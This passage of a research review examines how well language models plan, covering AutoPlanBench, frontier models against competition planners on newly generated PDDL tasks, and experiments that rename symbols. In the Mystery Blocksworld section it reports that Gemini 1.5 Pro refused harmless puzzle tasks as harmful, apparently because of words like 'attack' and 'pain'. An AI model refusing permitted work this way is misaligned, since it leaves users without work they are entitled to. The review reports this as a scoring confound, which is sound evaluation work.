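ReAct tended to solve either most of the tasks in a set or very few. It solved none in 20 of the 41 sets, under a quarter in another seven, and more than 60% in 12. The other two sets, with ten tasks altogether, fell in between. ReAct solved 26 of 27 tasks in one Logistics set, and 15 of 16 in Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children, where breadth-first search and the optimal planner solved none. But it solved none of the 49 tasks in the two Elevators sets, which are about moving passengers between floors. An average such as 27% therefore depends mostly on which domains a test contains, and is a poor predictor of performance in any particular domain.

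### Long plans and actions that cannot be undone

Stein and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences between domains. The first is plan length. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 with ReAct did best on the domains with the shortest plans. It solved every task in Visitall (where the shortest plans average 4.6 actions), 55% in Rovers (10.4) and none in Floortile (14.1).

Length can't be the whole explanation. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 with ReAct solved 10 of 11 larger Grippers tasks, which had up to 20 balls. A task with 20 balls needs at least 40 actions, since the robot has to pick up and put down each one. Length probably matters more when the actions affect one another than when the model repeats a short routine.

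The second explanation is dead ends. Stein and colleagues observe on the project's website that language models have trouble with domains that have irreversible actions, such as Floortile and Goldminer. In Floortile, a robot can't drive over a painted tile, so painting in the wrong order can cut it off from tiles it still has to paint. In Goldminer, a robot can clear rock with a laser, but using the laser on the place with the gold destroys the gold.

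Feedback helps little here because the simulator rejects only impossible actions. Firing the laser at the gold is allowed, so the simulator confirms it like any other action, and the language model gets no sign of the mistake until it is too late. A search program instead tries actions on a model of the world, so it can go back and explore another path when one gets stuck. This also explains why all four setups did badly in both domains, while breadth-first search solved 38 of the 40 tasks.

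Still, two domains are weak evidence, and they differ from the others in more than their dead ends. Floortile also has the longest plans and separate actions for moving in each direction, which the researchers mention as another possible difficulty. Dead ends are not always a serious obstacle. Rovers and Childsnack both have them, yet GPT-4o solved 18 of 20 Rovers tasks and ReAct solved nearly all the Childsnack tasks. According to *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), a study of the structure of planning benchmarks, the only way to reach a dead end in Rovers is to take a sample with a rover that can't reach the lander, since each sample is available only once. In Childsnack, a dead end can occur when gluten-free bread is used in an ordinary sandwich and a child who needs it has none.

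The competition results are also mixed on whether dead ends make planning harder. ReAct solved none of the 49 tasks in peg solitaire, where every jump permanently removes a peg. But it also solved none of the 49 Elevators tasks, where passengers can always ride back. The researchers could not run their method on Sokoban. Dead ends probably hurt a model when a natural-looking action leads into one, and matter less when common sense avoids them. An experiment that varied only the dead ends would test this, but AutoPlanBench does not include one.

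### What the gain from feedback consists of

Stein and colleagues conclude that a language model does much better as one part of a planning system than when it writes a whole plan itself. They attribute this to the simulator, which computes the states and feeds them back to the model. But when an action succeeds, the simulator only restates it, so the model gets new information only when it requests the current state or when it attempts an impossible action and is told why it failed. If these error messages are the main source of new information, Act and ReAct should lose most of their advantage when an impossible action counts as a failure.

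In the 2023 version, Stein and colleagues reported both ordinary coverage and a stricter score that counts a run as successful only if the model reached the goal without ever trying an impossible action. The table totals their GPT-4 results on 240 tasks across the 12 domains.

| Setup | Reached the goal | Reached it with no impossible action |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 60 |
| Chain of thought | 86 | 86 |
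| Act | 138 | 56 |
| ReAct | 170 | 100 |

Under the stricter score, Act did slightly worse than Basic, and ReAct's lead over chain of thought shrank from 84 tasks to 14. In Rovers, ReAct solved 11 tasks under the ordinary score and one under the stricter score. But in Ferry and Grippers, all of ReAct's successful runs were free of mistakes.

So most of the gain from feedback came from making an illegal move, reading why it was refused and trying again. The tables in the 2025 version leave out the stricter score, so they don't show how many of GPT-4o's 194 successes involved refused actions. Stein and colleagues warned in 2023 that trial and error is often not an option in the real world because of its costs and risks.

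The stricter score also has a weakness, because GPT-4 had little reason to avoid impossible actions, which only used up a step. If it had known that one mistake would end the run, it might have looked around more often or thought more carefully. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) built that rule into the test. Its tasks are also English descriptions that a language model wrote from PDDL files, and it tested four models on five domains in 1,800 episodes. In one condition, the model wrote a complete plan. In the other, it acted step by step, using tools to inspect or change the state, and an impossible action ended the episode.

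The ranking of the two approaches reversed. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a whole plan, but no agent solved more than 40% step by step. An agent working step by step need not do worse, because it could fetch the task description, write a complete plan internally and then carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this formally, and their step limit allows enough steps to do it. But the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most of their failed episodes ended with an impossible action.

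The two studies differ in their models and domains, so their percentages are not comparable. Together, they provide good evidence that step-by-step action raises coverage when mistakes have no penalty, but can lower it when they do. The better score for an application therefore depends on the consequences of a mistake. Ordinary coverage is a fairly good measure for a program that gets an error message after a mistyped command and can try again.

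The stopping rule also helps the policies, because the simulator ends the run as soon as the goal holds, without the model having to declare that it is finished. The effect was probably small. In the 2023 version, which required that declaration, GPT-4 solved 138 tasks with Act and 170 with ReAct. In the 2024 version, where the simulator ended the run, it solved 147 and 173.

### Errors in the translation

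The final score on a PDDL task depends on two translations, and either can go wrong. The program that checks the English snippets looks only for the right variables, so it can't detect a snippet with the wrong meaning. In the 2023 version of Ferry, for example, the fact that the ferry is at a place was translated as the place being at the ferry. The same wording appeared throughout, so a reader who followed the rules literally could still have solved the tasks. GPT-4 solved 40% of them with Act and all of them with ReAct. Stein and colleagues point out that the thoughts in ReAct's worked example happened to state the fact correctly.

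The translator from English back to PDDL can change what the model meant. If a sentence matches none of the domain's actions, the prompt tells the translator to choose one with a similar meaning where possible, which may make a faulty action legal. If a sentence contains two actions, an example in the prompt shows that only the first should be translated. Losing an action harms a whole plan more than a policy, because a model acting as a policy learns from the simulator's reply that only one action happened and can add the other.

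These errors probably explain little of the gap between the setups. Raw PDDL prompts need no translation in either direction, but GPT-4o solved only six more tasks with them when it wrote whole plans. The difference between Basic and Act was 74 tasks.

### One model and one worked example

All the 2025 results come from the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Most of the experiments were run in October 2024, and those on Beluga in February 2025. The four setups ranked in the same order with GPT-4. On the 12 domains that both versions contain, GPT-4 solved 77 tasks with chain of thought and 173 with ReAct, while GPT-4o solved 121 and 185, so ReAct's lead fell from 96 tasks to 64. The researchers had also changed the step limit and the worked examples in the meantime, so the better model may not account for all of the change.

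The worked example in the prompt can greatly affect the results. To save money, the first version of AutoPlanBench shortened the examples with thoughts to three steps, which in Movie left out some of the actions that every solution needs. With chain of thought, GPT-4 then failed every Movie task, and all its plans began like the shortened example. It solved 60% with the Basic prompt, which contained the full plan. GPT-4o solved all 20 Movie tasks with chain of thought.

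Coverage in a single domain is also uncertain. With Kambhampati's hand-written descriptions, GPT-4o solved 15 of 20 Blocksworld tasks in AutoPlanBench's Basic setup, but it had solved only 170 of the 600 PlanBench tasks with one worked example. Chance alone can hardly explain such a large gap, so the choice of tasks, the model release or the prompt layout must have contributed. The 15 of 20 is therefore not a reliable estimate of GPT-4o's general success rate in Blocksworld.

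A stronger planner than GPT-4o, o1-preview, had also come out a month before the experiments began. Corrêa and colleagues gave later reasoning models the raw PDDL files and had them write the whole plan at once, the setup in which GPT-4o did worst. AutoPlanBench's totals therefore show what models could do in 2023 and 2024. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the four setups on all 13 domains with a current reasoning model. Such a comparison would show how much feedback still helps when a model can check its own plan before answering.

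## Newly generated tasks: frontier models against competition-winning planners

In the tests described so far, a satisficing planner solved every task, so a language model could at best match it. Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on tasks that are also hard for planners. In the first version of their study (November 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 tasks and the planner LAMA solved 204. In the 2026 revision, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best of three planners solved 234.

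### How the study answers two common worries

The tasks come from eight domains in the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planners that train on small tasks before attempting large ones. Because anyone can download the competition's own tasks, Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new ones per domain, with sizes drawn from the same ranges. The new tasks are therefore unlikely to be in a model's training data. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that none of them exists online, but that matters only for the smallest ones, such as those with five blocks.

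Each prompt contains the PDDL domain file and problem file, two solved examples and a checklist of common mistakes. The examples come from Gripper and Logistics, which are not among the eight domains. The model gets one attempt per task and no tools, so it can't run code. Only the provider's own limit applies to its output. VAL checks every plan.

The planners are also strong baselines. LAMA won the competition's satisficing track in 2008 and 2011, and the other two planners did better than LAMA on these tasks. The best one still failed on 126 of the 360 tasks with 30 minutes for each, so a model had room to beat it. The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because LAMA starts each task with only the PDDL files, while a language model may have learned good methods for these domains from its training text.

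### The rise across model generations

The table combines both versions of the study. The figures for R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the first.

| System | Released | Reasoning model | Tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | no | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | yes | 157 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | no | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | yes | 155 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 205 |
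| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | yes | 245 |
| LAMA | | | 204 |
| Second planner | | | 227 |
| Third planner | | | 234 |

GPT-5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released only four months earlier. R1 is older than GPT-4.1 but solved nearly eight times as many tasks. The improvement is therefore associated with reasoning rather than release date, as it was on PlanBench. It is hard to doubt that reasoning helps, but the size of its effect is uncertain because the models differ in other ways and the study didn't test any one model with reasoning both on and off.

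### Where the models lead and where they trail

The first version gives the scores by domain, with 45 tasks in each:

| Domain | Size of the tasks | LAMA | R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 5 to 477 blocks | 28 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Childsnack | 4 to 284 children | 18 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| Floortile | 12 to 899 tiles | 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 1 to 470 passengers | 45 | 27 | 23 | 35 |
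| Rovers | 1 to 29 rovers | 34 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| Sokoban | 1 to 78 boxes | 21 | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Spanner | 1 to 474 spanners | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 |
| Transport | 3 to 49 vehicles | 33 | 16 | 22 | 27 |

GPT-5 nearly tied with LAMA because it solved 50 more tasks in Childsnack and Spanner combined, which offset the 49 fewer it solved in the other six domains. With only Spanner excluded, LAMA solved 189 tasks and GPT-5 solved 160.

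Spanner shows how a task can be hard for a planner and easy for a language model. An agent walks along a one-way path, collecting spanners that each work only once, and tightens nuts at a gate. Common sense suggests picking up every spanner on the way. LAMA relies partly on FF's simplified version of the task, in which spanners never wear out. One spanner then seems enough for all the nuts, so LAMA can easily reach the gate with too few. This is probably why it solved only 15 tasks. GPT-5 solved all 45, although Spanner is full of dead ends. This fits the pattern in AutoPlanBench, where dead ends did little harm if common sense was enough to avoid them.

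In Miconic, by contrast, LAMA solved all 45 tasks and GPT-5 solved 35, although the domain has no dead ends and the obvious method of delivering passengers one at a time always works. Since the tasks require no clever search, GPT-5's failures must come from slips in a long list of actions or from reaching its output limit.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any one of the three planners, but would have solved fewer than the three together. It led them in Blocksworld, Childsnack, Floortile and Spanner, and trailed them in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. The planners are strong in different domains, and taking the best of the three in each domain gives 253 solved tasks, eight more than Gemini. Picking the best planner for each domain requires knowing the results in advance, but running all three on every task would solve at least as many tasks without that knowledge. On three processor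 cores, this takes no longer than running one planner.

Adding a model to a planner helps for the same reason. Taking the better result of GPT-5 and LAMA in each domain gives 254 solved tasks. GPT-5 also solved three Floortile tasks that LAMA did not, so the two together solve at least 257.

### Long plans

Many of the models' valid plans have more than 200 steps. The longest, which GPT-5 wrote for a Miconic task, has 1,729, and each action had to be possible when it was taken. o1-preview's score on the small Blocksworld tasks implies that it got at least 98.9% of its actions right. A model with exactly that accuracy would complete a 1,729-step plan about once in 200 million attempts, so GPT-5 must have been far more accurate.

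The plan's length is a weaker indication of how hard the task was. Serving passengers one at a time takes at most four actions each (go to the passenger's floor, let them board, go to their destination, let them out), so even the task with the most passengers, 470, can be solved this way in at most 1,880 actions. GPT-5's plan is about as long as one would expect from such a routine. LAMA solved every Miconic task in 1,438 steps or fewer, so GPT-5's plan was at least 291 steps longer than LAMA's for the same task.

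### Short plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so a wasteful one scored as much as an efficient one. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a study from Google DeepMind, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro also finds shortest plans. They generated large Blocksworld tasks in which the blocks named in the goal start in different towers and have to end up in a single tower, whose lowest block stays where it is. For these tasks, a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

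```
shortest length = 2 × (number of blocks covering the goal blocks)
                + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)
```

In the simplest task of the hardest series, 50 blocks stand in six towers and the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16. Moving these ten to the table takes 20 actions, and picking up b3 and stacking it on b16 takes two more, for a total of 22.

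Google shows users a summary of Gemini's reasoning, which shows its strategy for this task. The problem file lists the facts in scrambled order, so the towers are not obvious from reading it. Gemini started from b3 and traced which block sat on which until it had listed all seven blocks above it. It did the same for b16, then wrote out the moves from the top of each tower downwards. Across the successful plans, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step, regardless of plan length. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works through the task step by step, which explains the steady rate better than recall of stored plans does.

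They also say that the model follows the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision", but by their own totals, Gemini solved about 58% of the tasks in the series with a growing number of goal blocks and found a shortest plan for 21%, which would mean that about one valid plan in three was optimal. When two goal blocks shared a tower, the success rate stayed the same but the share of optimal plans fell to 10%, and the valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

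The planners in this study had only 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. An optimal planner solved nothing in that time, and LAMA stopped solving tasks at about 25 goal blocks. Since clearing the goal blocks and then stacking them is already optimal in most of these tasks, the results are good evidence that Gemini can carry out an efficient routine on a huge scale, but weak evidence about optimal planning in general. To plan optimally, other researchers have a language model write a heuristic for a search program. In *LeanPlan* (2026), search with heuristics written by GPT-5.6 Sol solved 281 competition tasks optimally, while the planner Scorpion solved 221.

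### What the plans cost

LAMA ran on a single processor core. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that running the model takes more than 1,000 gibibytes of GPU memory. OpenAI and Google don't disclose their models' hardware needs. The experiments in the paper's first version cost $100.47 with GPT-5 and $9.13 with R1. These sums may cover both the 360 standard tasks and the same tasks with random names, of which GPT-5 solved 152. If so, GPT-5 cost about 14 cents per attempt, a third of what o1-preview had cost on much smaller tasks. GPT-5 always answered within the 30 minutes that the planners had.

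The researchers conclude that language models remain orders of magnitude less efficient than planners. The main exceptions are domains like Spanner, where planners do badly.

### Why other studies report poor results

Several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 reached much more negative conclusions about language models as planners than the study by Corrêa and colleagues did. Differences in the models, the type of task and the scoring explain most of the disagreement.

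Results depend most on the age of the models. The widest comparison, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025), tested 20 models on 160 tasks, giving them PDDL files and no solved examples. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote 27 valid plans, while a classical planner solved 138 tasks. The study came out in February 2025, five months after o1-preview, but none of the 20 was a reasoning model. Its result agrees well with GPT-4.1's 20 out of 360. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ranked among the top five at writing plans, which suggests that scores this low hardly distinguish between models.

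Recent papers don't always test recent models. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) still used Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, and allowed it 2,048 tokens per answer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, whose agents did badly when one impossible action ended the episode, published in the same month and included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an old and small model. They found that success varied more between models than between prompting methods, some of which used 5 to 22 times as many tokens for no clear gain.

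#### Puzzles that need search

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) included GPT-5 among the models it tested, so model age can't explain its results. The task was the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The puzzle has only 181,440 solvable positions, and each can be solved in 31 moves or fewer. GPT-5 solved 4 of 50 puzzles when the prompt gave only the rules, and 15 when it contained examples that imitated a search algorithm. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with the rules-only prompt and none with the other prompts.

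The 8-puzzle is small, but it lacks the kind of simple routine that solves Blocksworld or Miconic. Putting one tile in place usually disturbs others, so the model has to look ahead, which takes more tokens. In its best condition, which allowed further attempts with hints, GPT-5 solved 68% of the puzzles and used about 75,000 tokens for an average of 49 moves, or some 1,500 tokens per move. Gemini 3 Pro used 47 tokens per step in Blocksworld. This thirtyfold difference is large, though the ratio is rough because the models and set-ups differ. Higher token use also makes reasoning budgets matter more, and Schepanowski and Ling capped each answer at 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes. Sokoban is the competition domain most like the 8-puzzle, and GPT-5 solved a third of its tasks.

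In their most striking result, no model solved a single puzzle when choosing one move at a time from a list of legal moves, and GPT-5 looped back to an earlier position every time. Acting step by step had helped a great deal in AutoPlanBench, but there the prompt contained everything the model had done so far. Here each call showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, and the run ended as soon as a board position was repeated. A model that can't see which positions it has visited has no reliable way to avoid them. The result shows that GPT-5 is bad at picking moves without a memory, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 can plan with one.

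#### Maps, counting and exact answers

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor with one player, one box and one target in a row. The player solves it by moving in one direction until the box reaches the target. Yet GPT-5, R1 and the open-weight model GPT-oss 120B got steadily worse once the solution exceeded 25 moves. GPT-5 ran at medium effort with a limit of 32,768 tokens, but that limit can't explain its failure on a plan of 30 identical moves.

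The likely cause is miscounting. The prompt shows the corridor as a row of characters, most of them blank spaces, and the answer must match the single shortest solution exactly, so a model that miscounts the spaces by one scores zero. A PDDL file lists each location and which ones are adjacent, so a model can follow them one by one. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) similarly argues that PlanBench, AutoPlanBench and ACPBench-Hard share the same notion of planning and differ mainly in how they present a formal task to the model. The corridor results suggest that presentation alone can make a strong model fail a trivial task.

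#### Scores without a baseline

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote the 467 tasks in *PlanningBench* in ordinary prose, covering problems such as shift schedules, delivery routes and hiring plans. When a task has a clear best solution, the plan must be optimal, not just valid. They conclude that current models still struggle: GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting satisfied every requirement in 63.17% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53.25% and R1 in 33.07%.

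These figures are close to those of Corrêa and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of their 360 tasks (68%), and the second-best planner solved 227 (63%), almost exactly GPT-5.4's score on PlanningBench. Corrêa and colleagues describe their result as rivalling the state of the art because they compared the models with planners that also failed on about a third of the tasks. The PlanningBench paper reports no baseline apart from the models themselves, so its readers compare 63% with a perfect score. They can't judge whether 63% is poor without knowing how well a scheduling program or a skilled person would do.

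The marking is also less certain. VAL applies exact rules, whereas Zhao and colleagues had another language model, GPT-oss-120b, mark each answer against a checklist. GPT-5.4 met 92% of the requirements on average, so many of its failed plans probably broke only one or two, and one marking error can decide whether a task counts as solved. The share of tasks solved fell as the checklist grew. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell from 62% on tasks with one item to 20% on tasks with 15 or more. The reasoning budget had a smaller effect, with GPT-5.4 solving 58% of tasks at medium effort and 63% at the highest.

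#### Tools

None of the main tests in these studies let the model run code, so access to tools does not explain why their results disagree. Schepanowski and Ling acknowledge that models can often solve such puzzles by writing a basic search program, but they excluded this to isolate the model's own planning. A score without tools therefore understates what an agent with a code interpreter would achieve on a small puzzle. However, tools do not correct a model's misreading of the task. Monti and colleagues also let models describe the corridor in PDDL and hand it to a planner, and accuracy improved only modestly, probably because a model that miscounts the spaces writes the wrong corridor into the file.

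### Models released since mid-2026

Nobody appears to have rerun the 360 tasks with a model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The nearest results come from smaller or less comparable tests. For example, Armony and colleagues used a Blocksworld set that was too easy to separate GPT-6 Sol from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Cheaper and open-weight models have also become competent on ordinary domains. In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 solved an average of 89.38% of tasks across eight domains, including Logistics, Ferry and Miconic. In a test in *PDDLCoder* (2026), DeepSeek v4 Flash wrote plans directly from English descriptions and got 74.5% right with chain-of-thought prompting. Neither figure is comparable to the 245 of 360, because the tasks are different.

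Researchers have largely moved on from asking the newest models to write out plans. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol writes a program that solves every task in a domain, in some cases with a proof that it always will. This suits domains like Miconic, where one short loop replaces a list of 1,729 actions and avoids the risk of losing track partway through. It leaves open how well the same model would do on Sokoban or Rovers by reasoning alone.

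## Controlled experiments that rename the symbols

A score on standard tasks can't show whether a model works from the rules in its prompt or relies on what it has read about blocks and trucks. To separate the two, a program consistently renames the actions, facts and objects in a task and changes nothing else. Preconditions and effects keep their structure, so applying the same renaming to any valid plan for the old task gives a valid plan for the new one. A classical planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so it solves both versions equally well. If a language model solves fewer tasks after the renaming, it was relying on the original names, provided that nothing else in the prompt changed and the gap is too large for chance.

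### One puzzle under three sets of names

Valmeekam and colleagues called their renamed Blocksworld "Mystery Blocksworld", after a disguised domain by Drew McDermott. They used two kinds of disguise: real words with misleading meanings, and random strings. With the misleading words, the action for picking up a block looks like this:

```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (harmony) (planet ?x) (province ?x))
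  :effect (and (not (harmony)) (not (planet ?x))
               (not (province ?x)) (pain ?x)))
```

*Harmony* means that the hand is empty, *planet* that a block is on the table, *province* that it is clear, and *pain* that the hand is holding it. *Craves* means that one block is on another. With these names, the Sussman puzzle starts with c craving a, and the goal is for a to crave b and b to crave c. The table shows the valid plan under three sets of names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) used the random strings in the last column.

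| Step | Standard names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack c from a | feast c from a | xavirm c a |
| 2 | put down c | succumb c | jchntg c |
| 3 | pick up b | attack b | tltezi b |
| 4 | stack b on c | overcome b from c | deesdu b c |
| 5 | pick up a | attack a | tltezi a |
| 6 | stack a on b | overcome a from b | deesdu a b |

The tempting wrong plan still fails at the same point, because once a craves b, b is no longer a province and the model can't attack it. Anyone who has handled blocks would foresee this in the original version, but in the renamed version the only way to find out is to apply the rules.

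Besides using different names, the two English prompts describe the rules slightly differently. The standard one explains when a block is clear and leaves some effects of actions to common sense, whereas the renamed one lists every fact that each action makes true or false. This difference should, if anything, make the renamed version easier.

### The collapse of ordinary models

Valmeekam and colleagues gave models 600 Mystery Blocksworld tasks that match the 600 standard ones. The table shows each model's better result from two prompts, one with a worked example and one without.

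| Model | Standard names (of 600) | Misleading words (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 21 |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

No ordinary model reached 5%, and most solved nothing without a worked example. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it refused to answer, on the grounds that answering would be harmful. Words like *attack* and *pain* may have triggered the refusal. If so, misleading names can affect a score for reasons unrelated to planning.

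The researchers then gave GPT-4 the dictionary so that it could translate the task back into standard Blocksworld, but it still solved only 10%. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that language models are good at translating, so a model that could combine translation with planning should have closed most of the gap. That is a fair conclusion about GPT-4, but a model that writes its plan directly has to translate and plan at the same time. Writing out the reasoning first helps a little. With chain of thought, GPT-4.1 solved 18% of the four-block Mystery tasks in the study by Kharlapenko and colleagues, compared with 92% under the standard names.

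Meaningless names also hurt performance. In AutoPlanBench, Stein and colleagues replaced the Blocksworld names with "predicate1", "action1" and so on. GPT-4o had solved 13 of 20 tasks when writing whole plans and 17 when acting step by step with feedback, but it solved none either way with the generic names. Clumsy wording can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o solved 8 and 12 tasks with the crude template, which is just as clumsy but keeps the original names. Stein and colleagues did not report chain-of-thought or ReAct results for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether written reasoning would have helped.

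### o1-preview and the competition tasks

o1-preview solved 52.8% of the Mystery tasks, twelve times GPT-4's best score. To check whether it had simply learned the Mystery vocabulary from the internet, Valmeekam and colleagues made a new version with random strings, and it solved 37.3%. They also switched the prompt from English to PDDL for this test, so the difference between 52.8% and 37.3% is not purely an effect of the names. The 37.3% is nevertheless good evidence that o1-preview did not depend on knowing the Mystery words.

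The new names also made the model slower and less reliable. It took 40 seconds per task with standard names, 83 with misleading words and 111 with random strings. With random strings, it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible, a mistake it never made with standard names. It also recognised fewer of the impossible tasks, 16% compared with 27% with standard names.

Corrêa and colleagues repeated the experiment on their 360 competition tasks, replacing all names with random strings:

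| System | Standard names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks with random strings than with standard names, but still more than GPT-5 solved with standard names. The drop may be partly chance, because each model had only one attempt per task and scores in single domains varied a lot. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random strings than with standard names, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner tasks.

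Gemini 3.1 Pro also needed many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536. Random strings usually take more tokens to write than common words, so even copying the same plan uses more of the limit. Some of the remaining drop may therefore come from running out of tokens.

### A gradual renaming, and the limit on output

Debnath and colleagues took 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens.

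| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

Overall, the score fell from 27 of the 40 tasks to 16. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (52% to 80%, and 26% to 55%), but all five conditions used the same tasks, so the fall is probably real. The differences between successive conditions are too small to interpret.

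Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, and limited it to 2,048 tokens per answer. The reasoning model QwQ-32B used about 16,000 tokens per Mystery task in the experiments by Kharlapenko and colleagues, so the same limit would cut it off after about an eighth of its usual reasoning. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a system that has a model propose and repair plans, misleading names lengthened the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, and the researchers had to raise its token budget before it could beat a rival system. The result from Debnath and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about reasoning models, which can use extra tokens to make up for unhelpful names.

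The study is also weak evidence about Qwen 2.5-72B itself. In another run, the same model solved 30% of the tasks with standard names and 35% of those with meaningless ones. The researchers had generated the two sets separately, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows how much the score depends on which 40 tasks they chose. Even 40% is far above what ordinary models achieved on Mystery Blocksworld. Easier tasks probably explain much of this, since the shortest plans in the set that the 40 came from had a median length of only four steps. The printed prompt for renamed tasks also still contained the comment "Blocks planning domain", which reveals the original domain.

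### Some names are much worse than others

A single renamed version is a poor guide to how a model copes with renaming in general. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the same 300 four-block puzzles under 20 different sets of names. It solved 96% with the standard names and between 5% and 65% with the others:

| New names for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Solved |
|---|---|
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
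| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |

The researchers conclude that names are most harmful when they fit together into a different story, such as gardening. The cooking names don't fit this pattern well, since they are just as coherent but do much less harm. A simpler explanation works for the third row, where the names are nearly the opposite of what the actions do: *release* means pick up, and *grasp* means put down. This tests both planning and the ability to ignore a word's usual meaning.

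To look for signs that the model learns the new meanings, the researchers also recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, at each mention of an action. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the activations for *attack* grew more similar to those for other substitute names for picking up a block. When the researchers inserted averaged late-stage activations into an early part of the reasoning, QwQ-32B solved slightly more puzzles. The average gain was under two percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the adaptation causes success. The base model, without the reasoning training, adapted in much the same way when it read QwQ-32B's reasoning. This suggests that the base model lacks the habit of writing enough text to adapt to the new meanings.

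### Whether renaming removes memory

Renaming the symbols leaves the structure of a puzzle intact, so a model may still recognise it. QwQ-32B did best with random strings because it noticed that the task was Blocksworld and translated it back, which took about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that its training data contained some version of Mystery Blocksworld. With invented but pronounceable words such as *flixate*, which are equally meaningless, the model solved less than half as many puzzles as with random strings.

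Gemini 3.1 Pro also saw through the disguise in half of the competition domains. Its reasoning consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. The published scores for each domain allow a comparison of the two groups:

| Domains (180 tasks in each group) | Standard names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 104 | 97 |
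| Not recognised | 141 | 134 |

Both groups lost seven tasks, which is 7% of the recognised group's total and 5% of the other's. This is good evidence that Gemini did not solve the renamed tasks mainly by recognising a familiar domain and recalling how to solve it. If it had, its score should have collapsed in the domains it did not recognise.

It doesn't rule out every form of memory. A model can use a method it learned elsewhere without naming the domain, and several of the unrecognised domains have simple routines, such as delivering one passenger at a time, that a model trained on many similar problems would produce. The groups also differ in difficulty, and the domains weren't assigned to them at random. Recognising a domain also didn't prevent losses, since Gemini solved seven fewer Floortile tasks with random strings, though it solved four more in Transport.

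### Two readings of the drop

Kambhampati's group cites the effect of names as evidence that ordinary models retrieve plans instead of deriving them from the rules in the prompt.

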